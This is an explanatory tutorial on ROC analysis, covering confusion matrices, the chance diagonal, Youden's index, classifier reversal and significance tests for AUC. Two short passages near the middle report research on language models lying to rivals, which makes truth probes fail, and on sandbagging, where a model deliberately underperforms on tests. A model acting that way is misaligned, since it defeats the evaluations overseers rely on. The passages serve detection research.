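# ROC analysis: comparing classifiers with random guessing, and where the comparison misleads

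## What a ROC graph plots and where the method came from

A ROC graph is a square plot for judging classifiers, which are rules or programs that sort cases into two classes. The positives are the cases that somebody wants to find, such as fraudulent accounts or patients with a disease, and all other cases are negatives. The vertical axis shows the share of positives that a classifier catches, and the horizontal axis shows the share of negatives that it flags by mistake. A classifier that only answers yes or no therefore appears as a single point. Random guessing lands, on average, somewhere on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, so that line is the natural baseline.

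ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". The receiver was originally a device for picking a signal out of electrical noise. Researchers in psychology and medicine used the method before machine-learning researchers took it up around 1990. Machine-learning researchers usually cite "An introduction to ROC analysis", a 2006 article by the computer scientist Tom Fawcett.

### The outcome table

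Suppose a bank tries out a fraud detector on 50 old accounts. It has since established that ten of them were fraudulent and 40 honest. The detector flags 21 accounts, and nine of those are among the ten frauds. Every account then falls into one of four cells:

| | Fraudulent (positive) | Honest (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 true positives | 12 false positives | 21 |
| Not flagged | 1 false negative | 28 true negatives | 29 |
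| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Machine-learning researchers call this a confusion matrix. Four numbers from it matter here.

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the classifier labels positive: 9/10 = 0.9. Other fields call it recall, sensitivity or the hit rate.
- The false positive rate (FPR), or false alarm rate, is the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly labels positive: 12/40 = 0.3. Doctors usually quote its complement, specificity, which here is 0.7.
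- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right: (9 + 28)/50 = 0.74.
- The class prior is the share of positives among the cases: 10/50 = 0.2. In medicine this is the prevalence.

On a ROC graph the detector sits at 0.3 across and 0.9 up. Accuracy and the class prior appear nowhere on the plot.

Unlike accuracy, each of the two rates is calculated from a single column of the table, that is, from cases of one true class. Suppose the bank runs the same detector on a second batch of 50 accounts, 40 fraudulent and ten honest, and that accounts of each kind are no easier or harder to judge than before. The detector should now catch about 36 frauds and wrongly flag about three honest customers. TPR is still 0.9 and FPR still 0.3, but accuracy rises from 0.74 to 0.86 because the proportions of fraudulent and honest accounts have changed.

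*ROC Graphs* (Fawcett, 2003) gave the general rule that any measure using both columns will change when the balance between the columns changes. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually positive, is another such measure. It is 9/21, or 0.43, in the bank's first batch and 36/39, or 0.92, in the second.

The column argument shows only that adding more cases of the same kind to one class gives no reason to expect either rate to change. It assumes that the extra fraudulent accounts are "no easier or harder" to catch, which may not be true. If they came from a more skilful gang, TPR would fall. TPR can also change through sampling noise, since with only ten positives in the first batch, catching one more or one fewer changes it by 0.1.

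### The trouble with accuracy

Accuracy, the proportion of predictions that are correct, is the obvious way to score a classifier. In *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, the psychologist John Swets (1986) traced its use back to at least 1884, when a forecaster named Finley scored tornado predictions this way. A year later, Gilbert pointed out that accuracy depends on how often tornadoes occur, and that a forecaster who could not tell which days would have them could still score very high. The forecaster could do so by predicting "no tornado" every day.

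Charles Metz raised the same objection in medicine. In *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (1979), he observed that if 5% of patients have a disease, a physician who blindly declares everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (2001), Provost and Fawcett gave a machine-learning example with 999 negatives for every positive, where always predicting negative is 99.9% accurate. A detector that found the one positive in a thousand but raised two false alarms would be less accurate, at 99.8%. Provost and Fawcett reported that ratios of a hundred to one are common in fraud detection and that ratios in other applications have exceeded a million to one.

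The bank's detector has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its accuracy is 0.74, but flagging no accounts would be correct for 40 of the 50, an accuracy of 0.80.

Two tests can have the same accuracy but make a different mix of mistakes, even on the same patients, where the prevalence is the same for both. Metz showed this with two invented tests on 1,200 cases, 200 of them positive. Test A detects 140 of the positives and raises 100 false alarms, while test B detects only 80 but raises 40 false alarms. Each makes 160 mistakes, so both have an accuracy of 0.87, but A has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10, while B has a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.04. A doctor most worried about missing a case would want A, but one whose patients face dangerous surgery after a positive result might well want B.

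The tie also holds only at that prevalence. Metz wrote accuracy as a weighted sum:

accuracy = TPR × prior + (1 − FPR) × (1 − prior)

If 60% of the patients had the disease and the rates stayed the same, A's accuracy would drop to 0.78 and B's would be about 0.62.

The doctors' preferences differ because of error costs, the harm done by one false positive and by one false negative. Provost and Fawcett count a missed benefit as part of the harm and, for simplicity, assign no cost to correct answers. Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, and they found it hard to imagine a real domain where that is right. Their example is mushroom picking, where mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $500 and a false alarm costs $10 in staff time. The detector's mistakes on the first batch then cost $620 (one miss and 12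 false alarms). Flagging nobody is more accurate but costs $5,000.

This suggests that the complaints about rarity and unequal costs are largely the same. In the 999:1 case, "always negative" makes very few mistakes. If a missed positive did no more harm than a false alarm, always predicting negative could be a sensible policy. It looks absurd because people searching for a one-in-a-thousand case nearly always care much more about missing it than about a wasted check. Provost and Fawcett noted this link and mentioned an earlier suggestion to account for high-cost cases by including more of them in the training data.

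### Scores and thresholds

So far the detector has output only yes or no. Many classifiers first give each case a numerical score, and a person or program then picks a threshold above which cases are labeled positive. The bank's detector might score every account from 0 to 100 and flag those above 60. Lowering the threshold to 40 can only add to the flagged accounts, so TPR and FPR each rise or stay the same. Raising it has the opposite effect.

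A threshold can also be implicit. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow on an image has to decide how strong a suspicion is enough to call the image positive. Metz thought this threshold depended on the radiologist's style, how common they believe the disease is, and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

That makes his comparison of A and B harder to interpret. B catches fewer positives and raises fewer false alarms, as A might with a stricter threshold. With only one table for each, nobody can tell whether A and B are tests of different quality or the same test read with different thresholds. Metz's solution was to vary the threshold. For a blood test, the investigator applies a series of cut-offs to the same results. For images, the reader goes through the set again with instructions to be more or less certain before calling a case positive. Each threshold gives a pair of rates, which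 is plotted as a point on the test's ROC curve. If B's point lies on A's curve, the two tables give no reason to think that A is better at telling the sick from the healthy.

### From signal receivers to machine learning

The "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic" (ROC) comes from the problem of detecting a signal in a noisy voltage. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, imagined an observer who watches a voltage for a fixed time and then decides whether its source was noise alone or a signal plus noise. They asked what method the observer should use and what receiver would carry it out. A familiar example is a radar operator who has to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is a plane. An operator who answers "plane" to every blip will never miss a plane, so a count of hits is of little use without a count of false alarms.

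The first ROC curves probably date from the 1950s. Swets credited the graph to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox's 1954 paper, and thanked Birdsall for teaching him about ROCs "when he invented them". Acoustics Today (2021) likewise places the origin of signal detection theory, which includes the ROC graph, in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s. Popular accounts often put the first curves in the Second World War, as a way to assess radar operators. *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays*, a 2025 paper on tumour markers, repeats this version. Swets's account is better evidence than a retelling seventy years later, because he helped to develop the theory at Michigan as a young assistant professor.

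The Michigan researchers wanted to measure how well an observer can tell signal from noise, regardless of how often signals occur or how readily the observer says yes. They held that neither factor is part of the ability to discriminate, and that because both vary, an index that implicitly depends on them will be imprecise. This argument already contains almost everything that machine-learning researchers later valued in the graph. Psychologists soon applied the method to hearing experiments, in which subjects have to say whether a burst of noise contained a faint tone.

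The method then spread to medicine. Lee Lusted pointed out its promise for radiology in 1960, Metz wrote his tutorials at the end of the 1970s, and Swets described its use for diagnostic systems in general in 1988. In 2000 Swets, Dawes and Monahan argued for it in the *Scientific American* article *Better Decisions through Science*, complaining that proven techniques for improving yes/no diagnoses were "dangerously underused".

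Spackman's *Signal Detection Theory* (1989) brought ROC curves to machine learning, proposing them for evaluating programs that learn from examples. It described trying them on three kinds of program: neural networks, genetic search and systems that learn symbolic rules. The idea spread slowly. Provost and Fawcett took it up in 1997 for problems where the exact priors and costs are unknown. In *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (1998), Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi re-examined comparisons of standard learning algorithms on standard benchmark data, and concluded that the results cast doubt on what such studies had inferred from accuracy. By 2004, tutorial notes from the University of Bristol were predicting a "paradigm shift".

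Fawcett's 2006 article grew out of a technical report he wrote at HP Laboratories in January 2003. He wanted the report to be a tutorial for newcomers and a practical guide for researchers, because textbooks on data mining described the technique only briefly, if at all. Some of the points he collected had appeared in print, but "buried in text" as asides to other arguments. Others had circulated only by email. He warned that although the graphs look simple, the same misconceptions kept arising when people used them in practice.

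The central claim of this work is that a ROC graph separates how well a classifier discriminates from the conditions of its use, which are the class prior and the error costs. These conditions are often uncertain when a team builds a system, and they can change afterwards. Fawcett's examples of such changes include an epidemic that makes a disease more common and fraud that varies from month to month. With a ROC graph, the team can measure the two rates once and bring in the prior and the costs when it knows them.

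Provost and Fawcett themselves wrote that a graph that leaves out priors and costs "does a poor job of aiding the choice of classifiers". A reader can pick the better classifier by looking only when it is clearly better across the whole graph. Of Metz's two tests, A is higher and B is further to the left, and the plot doesn't show which one a hospital should buy.

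## Five classifiers on one graph: the corners, the diagonal and the area below it

Fawcett introduces the graph by plotting five yes/no classifiers, A to E. Coordinates give FPR first, so D, in the top left corner, is at (0, 1). A and B are also in the upper left half, with A further left and lower than B. C is on the diagonal at (0.7, 0.7), and E is well below the diagonal.

### Why guessing falls on the diagonal

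Imagine a fraud detector that never looks at the accounts and flags each one at random with probability q. Out of P frauds it flags qP on average, and out of N honest accounts it flags qN, so

expected TPR = qP/P = q

expected FPR = qN/N = q

The expected point is (q, q), which is on the diagonal. P and N cancel out, so the point is the same whether frauds are common or rare. In Fawcett's examples, a classifier that guesses "positive" half the time should get half the positives and half the negatives right, which puts it at (0.5, 0.5). If it guesses "positive" 90% of the time, it should catch 90% of the positives, but its FPR also rises to 90%. C performs like a classifier that guesses "positive" 70% of the time.

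A deterministic rule can perform the same as random guessing. If account numbers are unrelated to fraud, a rule that flags every account number ending in 7 should flag about a tenth of the fraudulent accounts and about a tenth of the honest ones. In general, TPR equals FPR exactly when a classifier's answers are statistically independent of the true class.

Accuracy can fail to distinguish this kind of guessing from real detection. In the bank's first batch, where 20% of the accounts were fraudulent, flagging one account in ten at random gives an expected accuracy of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, the same as the bank's detector. On the graph, the guesser is on the diagonal at (0.1, 0.1), and the detector is well above it at (0.3, 0.9).

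A single round of guessing will usually miss the diagonal. If the bank tossed a fair coin for each of its 50 accounts, the result would fall exactly on the diagonal about 6% of the time, above it 47% of the time and below it 47% of the time. A point slightly off the diagonal is therefore weak evidence that a classifier differs from guessing, and a significance test is needed to judge whether the distance is larger than chance would explain.

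A point on the line doesn't prove that a classifier is guessing, either. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) describes a classifier that gives half of one class the highest scores and the other half the lowest. Overall it looks no better than chance, although its scores aren't random. The same can happen with yes/no answers. Suppose half of the bank's frauds and half of its honest accounts are online accounts, and a detector gets every online account right and every branch account wrong. It catches five of the ten frauds and flags 20 of the 40 honest accounts, which puts it at (0.5, 0.5). Splitting the results by type of account would reveal the pattern.

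### The corners, and the space between them

The diagonal ends in two corners. At (0, 0) a classifier never answers "positive", so it raises no false alarms and catches no positives. At (1, 1) it always answers "positive". These constant rules are the guesser with q = 0 and q = 1, where chance no longer affects the result and the classifier always lands exactly on its corner. Their answers carry no information about any case because they are the same for every case, but a working classifier ought still to beat them as a baseline.

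D is at (0, 1), which represents perfect classification. Fawcett's informal rule is that one point is better than another if it lies to the northwest, with a higher TPR, a lower FPR or both. By that rule, D is better than the other four classifiers, and A and B are each better than some of the random classifiers on the diagonal. The rule doesn't rank A against B, because A has a lower FPR and B has a higher TPR. Some people choose between such points by picking the one nearest to (0, 1), but this ignores how serious each kind of error is.

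Fawcett calls classifiers towards the left of the graph, near the horizontal axis, "conservative". They classify cases as positive only on strong evidence, so they raise few false alarms but often miss many positives. Classifiers towards the upper right are "liberal" and classify cases as positive even on weak evidence. A is more conservative than B. Because positives are often rare, Fawcett thought the far left of the graph was more interesting. Among a million honest customers, for example, the bank's detector would raise 300,000 false alarms.

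"Conservative" and "liberal" describe how readily a classifier predicts the positive class, not how good it is. A guesser at (0.1, 0.1) is conservative even though it uses no evidence, and C is a liberal guesser.

A classifier at the bottom right corner, (1, 0), which Fawcett does not discuss by name, flags every negative and misses every positive. In the bank's first batch, it would flag all 40 honest customers and none of the ten frauds.

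### Youden's index: the height above the diagonal

A point (x, y) is y − x above the diagonal, because the diagonal's height at x is also x. This difference, TPR − FPR, is Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for D, 0 for C and both constant rules, and −1 for the bottom right corner. For the bank's detector, it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

The formula is older than the name. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published it in 1884, in response to Finley's tornado forecasts. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, set out how Peirce derived it. Peirce imagined that the answers came from two people. An infallible witness answers a share i of the questions, and an utterly ignorant person answers the rest, saying "tornado" at some rate j whatever the weather. Then

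TPR = i + (1 − i) × j

FPR = (1 − i) × j

and subtracting one from the other leaves i. The index is therefore the share of questions that an infallible witness would have to answer to produce the observed rates. The bank's detector does as well as one that is perfect on 60% of the accounts and flags three quarters of the remainder at random.

Finley made 934 forecasts for April 1884. Tornadoes occurred in 14 cases, and he predicted 11 of them. He also predicted tornadoes in 14 cases where none occurred. His score on Peirce's measure was 11/14 − 14/920, or 0.77. Always predicting "no tornado" would have been slightly more accurate, at 0.985 against his 0.982. *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from CAWCR, an Australian weather-research centre, gives him a lower Peirce score of 0.52 on the full set of 2,803 forecasts. It also points out a weakness of the measure, which is close to TPR alone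 when an event is rare. Finley's false alarms in April outnumbered his hits, but they lowered his score by only 0.015 because 920 cases had no tornado.

William Youden reached the same formula in medicine. His *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950) explains that an unerring test poses no statistical problem, but the search for one produces a series of partly successful tests. Doctors need an objective way to rate these and to decide whether two of them really differ. Metz's two invented tests tied on accuracy but have J values of 0.60 and 0.36. However, J gives the two rates equal weight, regardless of the prior and how serious each kind of error is.

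Doctors still use the index. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, gave a rule of thumb that a test's sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1. Since specificity is 1 − FPR, this means the test must lie above the diagonal. The medical commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* calls a test with a negative J "misleading". That is right for a doctor who takes the results at face value, but one who knows the test is misleading can reverse them.

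### Reversing a classifier

J is negative for E. Fawcett's remedy is to reverse the classifier, treating every "yes" as a "no" and vice versa. The reversed classifier catches exactly the positives that the original missed, so its TPR is 1 − y. It wrongly flags exactly the negatives that the original cleared, so its FPR is 1 − x. Reversal therefore moves a point from (x, y) to (1 − x, 1 − y).

Reversing a classifier's decisions rotates its point a half-turn around the centre of the graph, which is easy to confuse with a reflection in the diagonal. The bank's detector moves from (0.3, 0.9) to (0.7, 0.1), whereas a reflection would put it at (0.9, 0.3). In his 2003 report, Fawcett mistakenly wrote that true positives become false positives and false positives become true positives, which would swap the two axes. He also described E as the reverse of A, but it is the reverse of B. The 2006 article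 corrects both statements.

A classifier in the bottom right corner, (1, 0), gets every answer wrong, so reversing its answers makes them all right and moves it to (0, 1). It is the worst classifier to act on as it stands, but it is as informative as the perfect one. Reversal changes the sign of J but not its size. A test with a J of −0.5 is therefore more useful than one with a J of 0.1 to anyone who knows to reverse it, although it fails the doctors' rule of thumb. Reversal does not improve a classifier on the diagonal. C would move to (0.3, 0.3), and the constant rules would trade places.

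The trick can also work on part of a classifier. Flach and Wu (2005), in *Repairing concavities in ROC curves*, looked at points that fall below the line joining two other points, even if they are above the diagonal. Suppose a detector's strict threshold gives (0.1, 0.5), its middle threshold gives (0.4, 0.55) and its loose threshold gives (0.5, 0.9). Moving from strict to middle adds many false alarms and hardly any frauds, while moving from middle to loose adds many frauds and few false alarms. The scores in this range are in the wrong order. If the bank flags everything above the strict threshold plus the accounts between middle and loose, and leaves the band between strict and middle alone, it gets

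FPR = 0.1 + (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2

TPR = 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.55) = 0.85

Ordinary reversal is the special case in which the two outer points are the constant rules. Flach and Wu tried their repairs on 23 standard data sets and got the best results with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. When they held back two sets of labelled cases for checking, the repairs significantly improved naive Bayes on more than half of the data sets and made it worse on one.

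### When reversing is bad advice

A list of yes and no answers doesn't show whether it came from B or from E. Somebody has to compare the answers with the truth, so reversal needs labelled cases. It also needs enough of them, because a classifier that guessed by tossing a fair coin would fall below the diagonal nearly half the time on the bank's 50 accounts, and reversing its answers would only produce more random guesses.

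A related mistake is to look at the results, pick whichever direction scored better, and then compare that score with the usual chance level. The effect is easiest to see with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so random scores give 0.5 on average. Take two positives and two negatives and rank them at random. There are six equally likely orders:

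| Order, highest score first | AUC | AUC in the better direction |
|---|---|---|
| + + − − | 1 | 1 |
| + − + − | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| + − − + | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| − + + − | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| − + − + | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| − − + + | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Choosing the direction after seeing the results raised the chance level from 0.5 to 0.75. The effect shrinks slowly as the data grow. Random scores would give an average AUC of about 0.58 with ten positives and 40 negatives, and about 0.53 with 100 of each. The bank can avoid the problem by fixing the direction in advance, or by choosing it on one set of accounts and measuring the AUC on another.

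Whether a classifier does better or worse than guessing can depend on the kind of case, even when that result is well established. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models give a higher probability to an improbable event than to an impossible one, where guessing would be right half the time. When both sentences used words unrelated to the context, six models from the Yi and SmolLM families were right in 68% to 77% of cases. When only the impossible sentence used a related word (for example, soup eaten by a spoon, compared with soup eaten by an astronaut), the same models were right in 23% to 36%. Reversing the models' answers would raise their accuracy in the second comparison but lower it in the first.

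The direction can also change as the system changes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tracked truth probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and score whether a statement is true, as models came to lie more often to rivals. In all three training runs, the AUC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying in at least 90% of trials. In one run it then fell to 0.828 when the lying rate was 95.9%, to 0.372 at 96.4%, and finally to 0.000, which means the probe ranked every pair of cases in the wrong order.

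The rate of lying alone does not predict the flip. A version of Mistral-7B instructed to deceive lied in every trial, and its probe scored 0.970, while the probes for others with the same rate scored 0.000. In another condition, repeated runs fell on both sides of chance, and the paper warns against judging that condition by a single below-chance result.

Flach's more cautious repair for a curve entirely below the diagonal is to give every case the same score. This raises the classifier only to the diagonal, because it discards whatever information the scores held. It gains less than reversal when the direction of the scores is stable, but it can't backfire if the direction changes.

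### Below-chance scores as evidence of knowledge

Psychologists use scores below the diagonal to catch people who fake an impairment. In a test for feigned deafness, the examiner plays a sound on half of the trials and asks after each trial whether there was one. A person who can't hear has to guess, so they should end up near the diagonal. Someone who fakes deafness by deliberately answering wrong moves towards (1, 0), and has to hear the sounds to do so. Other forced-choice tests ask the person to pick the correct option out of two. On 100 such questions, a guesser gets 50 right on average and 40 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

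*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose doctors suspected faking. The patient had to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then pick it out of two. A five-year-old scored above chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after 10 and 15.

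In laboratory studies, such tests detect between 40% and 60% of fakers and correctly clear about 95% of genuine performers. As a classifier for faking, the method has an FPR of about 0.05 and a TPR of 0.4 to 0.6, which makes it conservative. Many of the fakers it misses mix right and wrong answers on purpose. Orthey and colleagues compared simulated guessers with 73 people, recruited among university students, who used this strategy to fake red-green colour-blindness. The task was to pick the green square 100 times. The number of correct answers barely separated the two groups (AUC 0.53). The number of switches between right and wrong answers separated them better (AUC 0.69), because people who try to look random switch too often.

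For half of the students, the squares also varied in transparency, and the AUC for correct answers in this group was 0.39. The test assumes that fakers give fewer correct answers than guessers, but these fakers tended to give more. Reversing the criterion would raise the AUC to 0.61. However, the 95% confidence interval for the original AUC ran from 0.28 to 0.51, which includes the chance value of 0.5, and the AUC for the group with plain squares was above 0.5. It would therefore be premature to base a new test on the reversed criterion.

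*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied the same idea to "sandbagging", in which a language model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Small models told to underperform tended to favour one answer position instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that always picks the first option follows a constant rule, and it will score at chance whatever its ability if the correct answers are spread evenly across the positions.

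A reliable below-chance score is evidence that the answers are connected with the truth, but we need other evidence to show that the errors were deliberate. The paper started from the idea that anyone significantly below chance must know the correct answer and be avoiding it. This is reasonable for a person who has understood a simple task, but too strong as a general rule. The models in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* scored far below chance when related words favoured the impossible sentence, and those words explain the scores without any instruction to hide the answer.

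## Twenty scored examples: drawing a curve and testing it against chance

Fawcett's article includes a ROC curve drawn from twenty test cases, ten positive and ten negative. The table lists them from the highest score to the lowest. For each case, the third column gives the point (FPR, TPR) for a threshold that flags that case and every case above it. For each positive, the last column gives the number of negatives with lower scores.

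| Score | True class | Point | Negatives below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | + | (0, 0.1) | 10 |
| 0.80 | + | (0, 0.2) | 10 |
| 0.70 | − | (0.1, 0.2) | |
| 0.60 | + | (0.1, 0.3) | 9 |
| 0.55 | + | (0.1, 0.4) | 9 |
| 0.54 | + | (0.1, 0.5) | 9 |
| 0.53 | − | (0.2, 0.5) | |
| 0.52 | − | (0.3, 0.5) | |
| 0.51 | + | (0.3, 0.6) | 7 |
| 0.505 | − | (0.4, 0.6) | |
| 0.40 | + | (0.4, 0.7) | 6 |
| 0.39 | − | (0.5, 0.7) | |
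| 0.38 | + | (0.5, 0.8) | 5 |
| 0.37 | − | (0.6, 0.8) | |
| 0.36 | − | (0.7, 0.8) | |
| 0.35 | − | (0.8, 0.8) | |
| 0.34 | + | (0.8, 0.9) | 2 |
| 0.33 | − | (0.9, 0.9) | |
| 0.30 | + | (0.9, 1) | 1 |
| 0.10 | − | (1, 1) | |

### Going down the list

The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is higher than every score. Lowering the threshold past a positive moves the curve up by 1/10, because the classifier now catches one more of the ten positives. Lowering it past a negative moves the curve right by 1/10. With P positives and N negatives, the steps are 1/P and 1/N. A program therefore only needs to sort the cases by score and go down the list once, keeping two running counts, rather than build a new outcome table for every threshold.

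The resulting curve is a staircase from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With so few cases, the steps are coarse, and the lowest nonzero FPR possible with this test set is 0.1.

Fawcett pointed out that the obvious threshold of 0.5 isn't the most accurate one here, even though the classes are balanced. It puts the classifier at (0.4, 0.6), with an accuracy of 0.60, while a threshold of 0.54 puts it at (0.1, 0.5), with an accuracy of 0.70. The 0.70 is probably slightly too high, since it is the best result from trying every threshold on the same twenty cases.

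### Tied scores

Fawcett's cases all have different scores, but truncating the scores to one decimal place creates ties. Six cases tie at 0.5, three of them positive, and eight tie at 0.3, again with three positives. A sorting routine often keeps tied cases in the order of the data file, and that order can change the area under the staircase even though the classifier is the same. If the file lists positives first, the staircase goes up before it goes right in each tied group, and the area is 0.80. The area drops to 0.56 if the file lists negatives first.

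The corners inside a tied group are fictitious, because no threshold can flag one of the tied cases without flagging the rest. The remedy is to count the whole group before plotting the next point. At a score of 0.5 the curve then goes in a straight line from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6). Fawcett justified the sloping line as the average of the most optimistic and most pessimistic orders. The area comes to 0.68, halfway between 0.80 and 0.56. (The original scores also give 0.68, but this is a coincidence.)

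At worst, ignoring ties can make a classifier that gives every case the same score appear perfect. Its ROC curve should be a single straight line along the diagonal, but if the ties are ignored and the positives are listed first, the curve will match that of a perfect classifier.

### Counting pairs

The ten steps up and ten steps right divide the graph into 100 small squares, one for each pairing of a positive with a negative. A square lies under the curve exactly when its positive has a higher score than its negative, so the area under the curve equals the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. The last column of the table adds up to 68 such pairs, so the AUC is 0.68. A tied pair counts as half because the sloping line leaves half of the tied squares' total area under it.

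Two positives near the bottom of the list, with scores of 0.34 and 0.30, account for 17 of the 32 pairs in the wrong order. Without them, the AUC would be 65/80, or 0.81.

Statisticians already used this count in the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by counting how often a member of one exceeds a member of the other. The test is equivalent to Wilcoxon's rank-sum test, and the count can also be calculated from ranks. If the lowest score has rank 1 and the highest has rank 20, the positives' ranks add up to 123. Subtracting the smallest total that ten cases could have, 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, gives 68 again.

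Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, brought this link to machine-learning readers and cautioned that a curve drawn from only a few thresholds systematically underestimates the area, because the straight lines joining the points run below the true curve. With a reasonable number of points, the underestimate should not be severe.

### Does 0.68 beat guessing?

Fawcett's curve never drops below the diagonal and looks reasonably good. The following test is not in Fawcett's article but is short enough to do by hand.

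Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average. The 100 pairs overlap, so they carry much less information than 100 separate coin tosses. A positive that happens to get a high score will score above most of the ten negatives at once. Treating the pairs as separate tosses would give a standard error (the typical distance of the result from its expected value) of 0.05 and put the AUC of 0.68 at 3.6 standard errors above chance, overstating the evidence.

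The overlap can be worked out exactly. A single pair has a variance of 1/4. When two pairs share a case, say one positive compared with two negatives, the positive beats both with probability 1/3, because each of the three cases is equally likely to come top. Independent pairs would give 1/4, so the covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each pair shares its positive with nine other pairs and its negative with nine more. The variance of the AUC is therefore

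(1/4 + 18 × 1/12) / 100 = 21/1200

or, for any P and N without ties, (P + N + 1)/(12PN). The square root of 21/1200 is about 0.13, so

z = (0.68 − 0.5)/0.132 = 1.36

and the two-sided p-value is about 0.17. Random scores would land at least this far from 0.5, in one direction or the other, about one time in six.

The z-value relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for twenty cases. A permutation test avoids this approximation by shuffling the true labels among the cases, recalculating the AUC each time, and counting how often the result is at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. There are only 184,756 ways to place ten positives in a list of twenty, so a computer can try them all, which gives an exact p-value of 0.19. On a test set of this size, a single classifier needs an AUC of at least 0.77 for its p-value to fall below the usual 5%.

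Bradley gives a standard error that applies when the classifier may be better than chance. For this curve it is 0.12, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.92. The data are consistent with both a useless classifier and a very good one. A larger test set would narrow the interval. With 25 positives and 25 negatives, the same AUC of 0.68 would have a p-value of about 0.03.

The height of the curve is no better as evidence. At its best point, (0.1, 0.5), Fawcett's classifier is 0.4 above the diagonal, which is its largest Youden's index. But a curve can stray from the diagonal at many points, and about 42% of random orderings of ten positives and ten negatives get at least 0.4 away from it somewhere. This largest gap is the statistic used in the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. About 95% of random orderings stay less than 0.6 from the diagonal throughout, so a band extending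 0.6 above and below it would show roughly what chance can produce. Macskassy, Provost and Littman (2003), in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, mention an earlier use of this kind of band, drawn around the expected performance of a random classifier on a given test set. Few published ROC graphs include one, though it would help readers judge whether a curve could be due to luck.

### The best of many classifiers

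Fawcett wrote that there is no conclusive test of whether a classifier that looks slightly better than random really is. A p-value of 0.17 means that guessing would do this well 17% of the time, not that there is a 17% chance the classifier is guessing. The calculation also assumes that only one classifier was tested, but people commonly try many and report the best. For that case, Fawcett referred readers to a method that George Forman, a researcher at HP Laboratories, had published in 2002.

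Forman's 2004 patent application, *Predictive data mining process analysis and tool*, describes an attempt to predict which chemical compounds would bind to a target. The training data had 139,351 yes/no features, but only 42 of the 1,909 cases were positive. The best of 114 competing classifiers scored 68.4 on a test set of 634 compounds. The score is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, in percent, so guessing gets 50.

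Forman then generated about 3,500 naive Bayes classifiers, each using only four features picked at random. The spread of their scores almost matched that of the 114 serious entries. The median in both groups was about 50, and the best random-feature classifier beat the winner. This suggests that the winning score of 68.4 is roughly what you would expect from the best of many poor classifiers.

A classifier can match a baseline of this kind without guessing. In another of Forman's examples, the competing classifiers were barely better than the simple ones, but every score was between about 70 and 94. If guessing the majority class scored only 60, all of them might be useful, though the competing classifiers wouldn't be worth the extra effort. In the chemical task, the median of 50 suggests guessing. Even there, the compounds might be predictable by some other means, since a classifier that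 learned the training pattern well could still fail because the test compounds came from a somewhat different distribution.

Forman suggested a quick check: multiply the share of random-feature classifiers that beat the winner by the number of competitors. If the result is more than one or two, the winner may just be the luckiest of a mediocre group. The same arithmetic works with pure guessing. A random ordering of Fawcett's twenty cases reaches an AUC of 0.68 or more about 9.5% of the time, so a team that tried twenty useless classifiers on them should expect about two to score that high. The best of twenty independent guessers would reach an AUC of about 0.87 or more in only one contest in twenty.

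Forman and Cohen (2005), in *Beware the Null Hypothesis*, published tables of such critical values for AUC and three other measures. They warned that the risk is especially high when the test set has few positives or few negatives, no matter how large the training set is. A team can also run its own permutation test, provided that it repeats the whole comparison each time it shuffles the labels and records the highest AUC. Testing only the winning classifier on shuffled labels would not account for its having been selected for its high AUC.

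### Averaging curves and drawing bands

Researchers often have several curves for one method because they tested it on several samples or used cross-validation. In cross-validation, they split the data into, say, ten parts (folds) and test a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. They usually average the curves in one of two ways. Vertical averaging fixes an FPR and takes the mean of the curves' TPRs at that FPR. A practical weakness is that users of a classifier can't set the FPR directly. Threshold averaging instead fixes a threshold, finds each curve's point at that threshold, and averages the points' FPRs and TPRs separately.

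Either method also gives a spread at each position, and so a confidence interval. Joining the ends of these intervals makes a band around the average curve, which might be called a 95% band. Macskassy and Provost, in a 2004 paper also called *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, tested whether such bands contain 95% of new curves. They trained a decision tree to tell two types of forest cover apart, then drew 1,000 test samples of 12,500 cases each and built bands from the resulting curves. They drew another 1,000 samples and counted how many of the new curves stayed entirely inside, which should be about 950 for a 95% band.

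Bands from vertical averaging contained between 30% and 43% of the curves, depending on the distribution assumed. Bands from threshold averaging contained 42% under one distribution and about 0.2% under the other two. The 0.2% result is partly due to Macskassy and Provost using only the vertical half of each interval to build these bands.

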